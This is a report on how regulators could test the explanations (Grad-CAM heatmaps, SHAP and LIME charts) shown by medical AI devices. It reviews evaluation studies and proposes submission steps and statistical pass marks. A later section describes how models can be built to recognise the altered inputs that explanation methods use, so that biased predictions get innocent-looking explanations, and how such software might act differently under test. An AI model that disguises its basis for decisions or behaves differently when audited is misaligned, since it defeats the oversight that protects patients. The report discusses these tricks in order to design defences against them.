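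Jin and colleagues judged all 16 methods unsuitable for clinical use because they failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility. That conclusion follows directly from the scores for the knee, but for brain tumours it depends on whether 0.53 is good enough, which is a matter of opinion. The researchers note that there is no benchmark, and that how truthful a method needs to be may depend on the task and its clinical importance.

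The test of informative plausibility is closer to what a doctor needs than a simple comparison with an outline. One of the better methods, occlusion, covers parts of the scan in turn and records how the output changes. On brain tumour scans, its median plausibility score was 0.55 when the network was right and 0.24 when it was wrong, though the two groups overlapped heavily. On knee scans, both medians were 0.20.

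Some methods would be too slow to use in an emergency. On average, Grad-CAM took 0.7 seconds to explain a brain scan, while sampled Shapley values took about 37 minutes.

### Turning expert opinion into a compliance score

Sovrano and colleagues give each of ten explanation methods a single score for how well it suits the AI Act, without testing any of them on a model. They chose only methods that work with any type of model, so SHAP and LIME are included but Grad-CAM and integrated gradients are not. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing published research.

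A legal expert on the team decided which properties each part of the act requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a recommended one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. For Articles 13 and 14, the overall score is the average of a faithfulness score and a robustness score. SHAP's ratings for faithfulness were 5 for including only influential features, 5 for leaving out only irrelevant ones, and 3 for covering the model's full reasoning. It received 4 for both robustness properties. Dividing each rating by 5 gives

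$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.75\times 1+1\times 1+0.75\times 0.6}{0.75+1+0.75}+\frac{0.8+0.8}{2}\right)=\frac{0.88+0.80}{2}=0.84$$

The researchers consider coverage necessary only to a reasonable degree, and the published 0.88 implies that they gave it a weight of 0.75. SHAP ranks first with 0.84, followed by RuleSHAP (0.70), which uses SHAP to build if-then rules, and partial dependence plots (0.65), which show a model's average response to one feature.

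The scores are calculated transparently, but the weights and ratings behind them are matters of judgement. Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the rankings stayed the same. They did not vary the ratings, which experts are more likely to disagree about. Someone persuaded by Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem might rate SHAP 2 instead of 5 on each of the first two properties. SHAP's score would then fall to 0.63, moving it from first place to joint fourth.

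The scale is also misleading at the bottom. Sovrano and colleagues say the score can be read as a percentage of regulatory alignment, but a rating of 1 out of 5 means that a method does not exhibit a property at all. A method with none of the required properties would therefore appear to be 20% aligned.

Sovrano and colleagues say the scores are meant to help developers choose promising methods and are not proof of compliance. The scores are reasonable for drawing up a shortlist, but a notified body needs information about the particular device, which the scores don't provide. SHAP gets 0.84 whether it explains a sepsis alarm or a loan refusal, and whether the manufacturer chose a sensible baseline or a poor one.

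Němeček, Krutský and colleagues (2025), in *XAI Desiderata for Ethical AI*, also help developers choose a method, but they use a flowchart instead of a score. They treat medical diagnosis as safety-critical, so they prioritize robustness and whether experts can check an explanation against their own knowledge. They want faithfulness in every application because an unfaithful explanation is useless at best.

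### Explanations as part of the safety file

England's National Health Service requires safety files for health software, under one standard for manufacturers and another for the organisations that use their products. The files include a log of hazards and a "clinical safety case", which is an argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. Neither standard defines what evidence an AI system's explanations should provide. In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), Robert Gigiu proposes adding explanations to these files at five points, from the first search for hazards to monitoring after release. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, and the NHS has not adopted the proposal.

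Gigiu illustrates it with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis. SHAP scores averaged over many patients show that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and little on lactate and breathing rate. The safety team records this as a hazard because the model may miss unusual cases. After the developers add data and retrain the model, the SHAP scores look more balanced and LIME explanations match what doctors would expect. The team files these results as evidence that the model is valid.

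Recording the suspicion as a hazard is sensible, but the evidence that the developers fixed it is weak. No one in the example tests whether SHAP or LIME describes the model correctly. Lactate might have a low average score because few patients had the test. A model with more balanced scores does not necessarily catch more unusual cases of sepsis. The team could check this by counting how many such cases each version misses.

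Gigiu acknowledges that SHAP and LIME can be unstable, and wants explanations to supplement tests of performance, bias and safety. The most practical suggestion is to store every explanation with the exact version of the model and data that produced it, so that a hospital investigating a missed case knows which version of the model the explanation describes. Gigiu also calls for limits on how far explanations may drift after release, but gives no figures. Nobody has tried the framework in a working hospital.

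FUTURE-AI is broader still. Its developers published a first version for medical imaging in 2021, and Lekadir and colleagues published a guideline for all of healthcare in the *BMJ* in 2025. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on 30 best practices under six principles, one of which is explainability. The practices include logging the AI's predictions alongside clinicians' decisions and auditing regularly for declining performance. A regulator could cite this consensus to justify demanding evidence about explanations, but would need another source for the tests because the experts did not measure any explanations.

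*A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* describes a similar guideline for medical images called INTRPRT, which was developed from a review of 68 studies. INTRPRT advises developers to involve enough clinicians in designing and assessing a model. This may prevent developers from building explanations nobody wants, but clinicians cannot tell from a heatmap whether it reflects how the network works.

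### Would two laboratories get the same result?

General software toolkits make it easier for laboratories to run the same tests. Quantus, which Anna Hedström and colleagues released in 2023, groups its measures into six families: faithfulness, robustness, agreement with a marked region, simplicity, response to randomised weights, and mathematical properties such as whether the scores add up correctly. The toolkit is not specific to medicine, so its users must decide which measures matter for a given device.

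| Proposal | Basis of the result | Who judges | Pass mark | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lago and colleagues | Measurements, then a study with clinicians | Manufacturer, then clinicians | Left to each application | 150 synthetic mammograms, without clinicians |
| Jin and colleagues | Measurements, plus clinicians' views on the form of explanation | Developer and clinicians | None | 16 methods, brain and knee MRI |
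| Sovrano and colleagues | Ratings of published research | The researchers | None; ranks methods | No model or patient data |
| Gigiu | Explanations interpreted by a safety team | Clinical safety officer | None | A simulated sepsis system |
| FUTURE-AI | Expert consensus | Developers and users | None | Not a test of explanations |
| Quantus | Measurements | Whoever runs the software | None | General-purpose software |

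Two laboratories that measure the same heatmaps with the same network, images and settings should get nearly the same result. In practice they would often choose different settings, and Poolpol and colleagues' tests on breast MRI showed how much a score can change just because patches are removed in a different way. Shared software solves this only if the laboratories also agree on how to remove patches, how large a region to mask and where to set the cut-off for a heatmap.

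Clinicians' ratings vary much more. When neurosurgeons rated the quality of heatmaps for Jin and colleagues, their agreement was 0.009 on one measure, about what chance would produce, and 0.528 on another, below the usual minimum of 0.667. A second laboratory with different neurosurgeons could easily have reached a different verdict on the same heatmaps. Jin and colleagues therefore replaced the ratings with a score computed from tumour outlines, which had a correlation of 0.59 with the neurosurgeons' average rating. This score is easier to reproduce but only partly reflects the neurosurgeons' judgements.

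Sovrano and colleagues' formula always gives the same answer for the same ratings, but a second team would have to produce its own ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues report no test of whether independent experts would agree on them. Gigiu's safety officers might also disagree, with one seeing the low score for lactate as a hazard and another seeing it as a harmless result of missing tests.

Published studies rarely allow such comparisons. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a systematic review of imaging, diagnosis and rehabilitation, found that researchers report the faithfulness and stability of explanations inconsistently. The FDA scientists' case study is easier to check than most because its synthetic mammograms are public. Another laboratory could run the same images through its own detector, but it would need the original detector and the same masks to reproduce the published scores.

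## What could a regulator require, and could the test be gamed?

A regulator could require manufacturers to test a heatmap or a chart of SHAP scores much as they already test a device's diagnoses. They would state a claim, choose a pass mark beforehand and use fresh test data. American device rules contain precedents for most of these steps, but not for testing whether an explanation reflects the model. Manufacturers could game the tests, usually by choosing a method that makes their results look good and in the worst case by disguising the model. An independent tester would therefore need access to the model.

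### A submission for a pneumonia heatmap

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that estimates the probability of pneumonia from adult chest radiographs and lays a Grad-CAM heatmap over each image. The closest precedents are two binding US rules on radiology software. The first, *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR), requires manufacturers to specify their test protocols in advance and show that the device improves readers' performance.

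The second rule, which FindLaw reproduces, covers software that marks, highlights or "in any other manner" directs clinicians' attention to possible abnormalities in a radiology image. A heatmap over a suspected pneumonia arguably does this, even if the manufacturer calls it an explanation. But both rules are about diagnostic accuracy, so a heatmap could satisfy them without showing what the network used to reach its result.

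A third precedent is the FDA's non-binding guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The table combines these precedents with steps that would be new.

| Step | What the manufacturer would submit | Precedent or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and context of use | "The highlighted area affected the score more than other areas of the same size", for radiologists reading adult chest radiographs | Precedent for stating users and patients; the testable claim is a proposal |
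| Exact method | Grad-CAM, the network layer, the software version, the colour cut-off and any baseline | Precedent for describing the device's algorithms; proposal for attribution settings |
| Negative controls | Results for random areas of the same size, and for a network with random weights | Proposal, loosely similar to a placebo in a drug trial |
| Realistic changes | Heatmaps at a lower radiation dose, after a slight rotation and from another scanner | Precedent for testing accuracy on different equipment; proposal for heatmaps |
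| Metrics and pass marks | A plan dated before the test | Precedent in device and drug rules |
| Independent test data | Images that nobody used to train the network or choose the heatmap's settings | Precedent for the network; proposal for the settings |
| Subgroups | Separate results for groups such as patients X-rayed in bed | Precedent for accuracy; proposal for heatmaps |
| Reader study, if the manufacturer claims a clinical benefit | Radiologists' results with the output alone and with the heatmap added | Precedent for the whole device; proposal for the heatmap |
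| Retesting | New results after any change to the network or the heatmap | Precedent for the network; proposal for the heatmap |

Every later test depends on what the manufacturer claims the colours mean. If the manufacturer keeps that claim vague, the regulator could ask a sample of radiologists what they think the colours mean and test the most common answer. If 25 of 30 radiologists believe the colours show what the network relied on, the manufacturer would have to prove that they do or change the display.

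A manufacturer could also test several attribution methods and report only the best result. Elangovan and Ting warn of this because a network's heatmaps can look stable with one method and much less stable with another. The submission should therefore list every method and setting the manufacturer tried. Drug regulation offers a precedent. US law requires companies to register most later-stage trials near the start, which makes failed trials harder to hide.

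A developer who tests many versions of a heatmap may also find one that passes by luck. Suppose the true performance of 20 versions is exactly at the pass mark, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.975^{20}$, or about 40%. The developer should choose one version first and then test it on images that played no part in the choice.

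To claim that the heatmap itself helps, the manufacturer's reader study would have to include radiologists who see the network's output without the heatmap. The US rules do not require this.

### A worked example of a pass mark

This illustration uses invented figures. The manufacturer takes 300 radiographs, simulates a lower radiation dose and counts a case as stable if the old and new heatmaps overlap by an agreed amount. In 276 cases (92%) they do. A different 300 patients would give a slightly different percentage, so the regulator compares the pass mark with the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The Wilson formula for that lower bound works well for percentages close to 100:

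$$\text{lower bound}=\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}-z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of cases that were stable, $n$ is the number of cases, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Group | Stable cases | Share | Lower bound | Pass mark of 85% | Pass mark of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 276 of 300 | 92% | 88.4% | Pass | Fail |
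| Patients X-rayed in bed | 34 of 40 | 85% | 70.9% | Fail | Fail |

A manufacturer that reported only the 92% would appear to clear both pass marks. It would need 281 stable cases out of 300 to actually clear the 90% mark.

Generic drugs have to meet a similar standard. A company compares the level of its drug in the blood with that of the original, and regulators generally require the whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio to lie between 80% and 125%. A small study can fail even if its average ratio is close to 100%, because its confidence interval may be too wide.

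The heatmap failed the test among patients X-rayed in bed, but 40 cases are too few to tell whether it is less stable for them. With so few, at least 39 would have to be stable to clear 85%. If the true rate in this group were 92%, the manufacturer would need about 180 cases for an 80% chance of passing. Until it has enough cases, the manufacturer could switch the heatmap off for these patients or warn radiologists that nobody has shown it to be stable for them.

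Requiring a heatmap to pass in every subgroup could also reject good heatmaps. If a good heatmap has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten separate subgroups, its chance of passing in all ten is only about 11%. The US rule on cancer software avoids this because it requires enough cases to estimate performance in each important group but doesn't set the same pass mark for all of them. A regulator could do the same for heatmaps and set strict pass marks only for the two or three groups where it has most reason to expect problems.

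### How risk could justify the threshold

Lago and colleagues note that some applications may need high stability more than high fidelity, and others the reverse. A regulator could derive a threshold from the harm that bad explanations cause. Let $a$ be the largest acceptable number of extra wrong decisions per patient, and $h$ the chance that a bad heatmap leads to a wrong decision. The share of good heatmaps must then be at least

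$$t=1-\frac{a}{h}$$

If 1 in 100 bad heatmaps leads to a wrong decision, a regulator that accepts one extra wrong decision per 1,000 patients can allow 100 bad heatmaps per 1,000 patients, so the pass mark is 90%. If it accepts 1.5 extra wrong decisions, the pass mark is 85%. The heatmap in the example clears 85% but not 90%, so raising the limit by 0.5 wrong decisions per 1,000 patients would change the result from fail to pass.

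Researchers could estimate $h$ by showing clinicians deliberately wrong heatmaps, though they would need about 1,500 readings to measure a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point. The regulator should publish its choice of $a$, which is a value judgement. This calculation suits a fidelity test better than a stability test, because a heatmap that moves when the dose falls is not necessarily misleading.

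The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI proposes sorting devices by how actively the software intervenes, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how severe the consequences could be (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). More severe consequences would justify a smaller $a$, and $h$ is probably larger where clinicians have less opportunity to check the software. Both changes raise the pass mark.

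Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, in *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation*, propose a score for AI medical devices in Europe. Devices with high scores would need extensive clinical studies before approval, while those with low scores could rely more on evidence gathered after they go on sale. Of the clinical experts they consulted, 90% supported weighing risks against benefits in this way and 80% supported using a score. The score helps decide how much evidence a device needs but does not set a pass mark for explanations.

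### Retesting after a change

Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer tells the FDA which updates it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new submission. In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA recommends setting acceptance criteria in advance and comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If an update fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the cause, it should record the failure and not release the update.

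The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. Suppose a manufacturer allows each update to lower a heatmap's stability by up to three percentage points. Five updates that each lower it by two points would all pass when compared with the previous version, but together they would reduce stability from 92% to 82%.

A manufacturer could apply the same plan to its attributions, rerunning the tests whenever it retrains the network or changes the attribution method, the baseline or the colour cut-off. A new colour cut-off can double the area that a radiologist sees highlighted, though developers may regard the change as cosmetic. Elangovan and Ting also want regulators to check after sale that hospitals are using the attribution method that the manufacturer tested.

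The FDA's guidance recommends telling users about updates, for example through a version history. That history could also record changes to the heatmap, so a radiologist who notices a difference can find out whether the network changed or only its explanation.

### Can a bad model be given a good explanation?

A manufacturer can build a model whose explanations look sound but hide what it bases its predictions on. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated by race but for which LIME and SHAP gave harmless-looking explanations. Both methods test a model on artificially altered cases, many of which don't resemble real ones. The models were designed to treat those cases differently, so their predictions for real people stayed biased. The experiments used data on crime and credit, but the weakness is in the explanation methods, so a manufacturer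 could use the same trick in a medical model. For example, software that ranked patients for follow-up by their insurance could display a chart that listed only age and blood results.

*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against one known trick, but other tricks may still work. A tester can avoid the problem by examining the software's predictions directly. Even if its chart shows no bias, the software is biased if real patients with similar medical needs get different priorities depending on their insurance.

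Deliberate disguise is probably rare among device makers, who risk prosecution and the loss of their product. A manufacturer is more likely to pick the most convenient of several defensible explanations. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) identify four choices that allow this: the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data. On a diabetes data set, they trained two kinds of model that agreed on 94% of predictions. SHAP still gave different explanations for a patient on whom the models agreed. On breast tumour data, SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same model trained on random labels.

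Bordt and colleagues' main argument is about incentives. When the provider and the reader of an explanation want the same thing, both gain from the most informative one. But when a bank refuses a loan, it gains from an explanation the customer cannot contest. Because a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, the customer cannot prove that another explanation would have been more correct. The researchers conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve the law's aims in such disputes.

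They count medical diagnosis as at least partly cooperative, because a company that makes software for detecting skin cancer wants to help the doctors who use it. That is true while the company is designing the software, but may not be true when it seeks approval or after a missed cancer, when the company might prefer a heatmap that shifts the blame to the doctor. Software that insurers use to refuse care is adversarial from the start.

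The argument is persuasive about vague explanations, but less so about precise ones. There is no single correct answer to why the network suspected pneumonia, but a tester can check whether replacing a particular area with healthy lung lowers the score more than replacing any other area of the same size. A regulator can therefore limit a manufacturer's freedom by requiring precise claims, although the manufacturer would still choose which claim to make.

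### Who should run the tests?

The manufacturer will always run most of the tests, because it has the model and the data. The American Medical Association demands that independent bodies judge explainability, which would require them to repeat at least some of those tests. How much they can learn depends on their access to the model and the data.

| Question | Tester can only query the model | Tester also has the code, weights and training data |
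|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation match the effect of changing the input? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the results hold in subgroups? | Yes, with the tester's own cases | Yes |
| Does the heatmap change when the weights are random? | No | Yes |
| Does the software behave differently under test? | Hard to rule out | Easier to detect, but not certain |
| Is the baseline the correct one? | No single answer | No single answer |
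| Does the explanation help doctors? | No, this needs a reader study | No, this needs a reader study |

Bordt and colleagues think that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and look for bad decisions directly. This is good advice for the examiner, but someone still has to check that any heatmap shown to radiologists is accurate. A radiologist reading a scan cannot run hundreds of queries, and will see the heatmap whether or not the examiner found it useful.

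A regulator could keep a hidden set of radiographs and run them through the device. It should test the heatmap as radiologists see it, including any smoothing. For generative AI, the FDA's discussion paper similarly proposes evaluating the finished product and not just the underlying model. Manufacturers could game the test by submitting repeatedly and learning from each result, so the regulator would have to limit attempts and replace the images. It would also have to protect trade secrets.

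Independence is harder to arrange than access. In Europe, manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, so those bodies have a commercial reason to be accommodating. In the United States, some manufacturers want less review before sale. The American College of Radiology (ACR) describes an October 2025 petition to exempt certain radiology AI from the FDA's usual premarket notification in exchange for added controls. The petition covers both device types whose rules serve as precedents here. Without that review, the FDA would lose its best opportunity to check a heatmap before doctors use it. The ACR suggests accreditation as an additional safeguard. Accredited hospitals could test the AI on a small set of local cases after each update, although few have the staff to do much more.

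### Are mandatory tests worth it?

Manufacturers are most likely to object to the cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that regulation that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Rademakers and colleagues, who have no such commercial interest, also worry that excessive demands could deprive patients of useful software and lead manufacturers to avoid the European market.

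Most of the proposed tests would be cheap because they need only a computer and images the manufacturer already has. The main expense is the reader study, which a manufacturer could avoid by not claiming that the heatmap improves decisions. The paperwork would still be harder for small companies than for large ones. A regulator could help by publishing test software and a template protocol.

False assurance is a more serious concern. Doctors already tend to trust AI more when they see an explanation, and an official pass could increase that trust without making the explanation more useful. A heatmap that passed only a stability test might still misrepresent what the network relied on. Regulators could prohibit phrases such as "validated explanation" and require a specific statement, such as "In 9 of 10 test cases, the highlighted area affected the score more than a random area of the same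 size". Many doctors will not read that statement, so regulators should also test the display on doctors and reject it if doctors accept more wrong outputs with it than without it.

Another objection is that fidelity measures, which often disagree with one another, are too immature to put into law. A law that named one measure in 2026 could oblige manufacturers to keep using it long after researchers had found a better one. Developers would also learn to optimise their heatmaps for the measure named in the law.

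The US rules on radiology software require "appropriate diagnostic accuracy measures" and give examples such as sensitivity and specificity, but do not prescribe one measure or a score. A law on explanations could likewise require a testable claim, a suitable measure and a pass mark set in advance, and leave the details to guidance that is easier to revise. This flexibility would let manufacturers choose easy tests. To limit this, the guidance could require every manufacturer to report the same comparison. For example, they could compare the effect of removing the highlighted area with that of removing random areas of the same size.

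Some critics would rather spend the effort on trials that measure patient outcomes. Rademakers and colleagues describe explainability methods as often inadequate, and recommend transparency about input data and continued checks of diagnostic performance. If a manufacturer can fund only one study, a trial of the whole device is usually the better choice, because patients benefit from correct treatment, not from faithful heatmaps. But a large trial takes years, and a manufacturer cannot repeat it after every update, whereas it can rerun an attribution test in days. A successful trial also would not entitle the manufacturer to misstate what its heatmap shows.

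These objections are mostly reasons to match the tests to the risk and to the manufacturer's claim. A proportionate scheme might look like this:

| What the manufacturer offers | Lower-risk use | Higher-risk use |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation of individual outputs | No attribution tests | No attribution tests, but stronger evidence for the predictions |
| An explanation of what the model used | Fidelity, negative controls and stability, tested by the manufacturer | The same tests with higher pass marks, repeated by an independent tester |
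| An explanation that improves decisions | The tests above and a small reader study | The tests above, a larger reader study with many wrong outputs, and monitoring after sale |

Under this scheme, a manufacturer could avoid the attribution tests by removing its heatmap. Some would, and doctors would lose a few accurate heatmaps. That loss seems acceptable, since reader studies have found only small and uncertain benefits from explanations.
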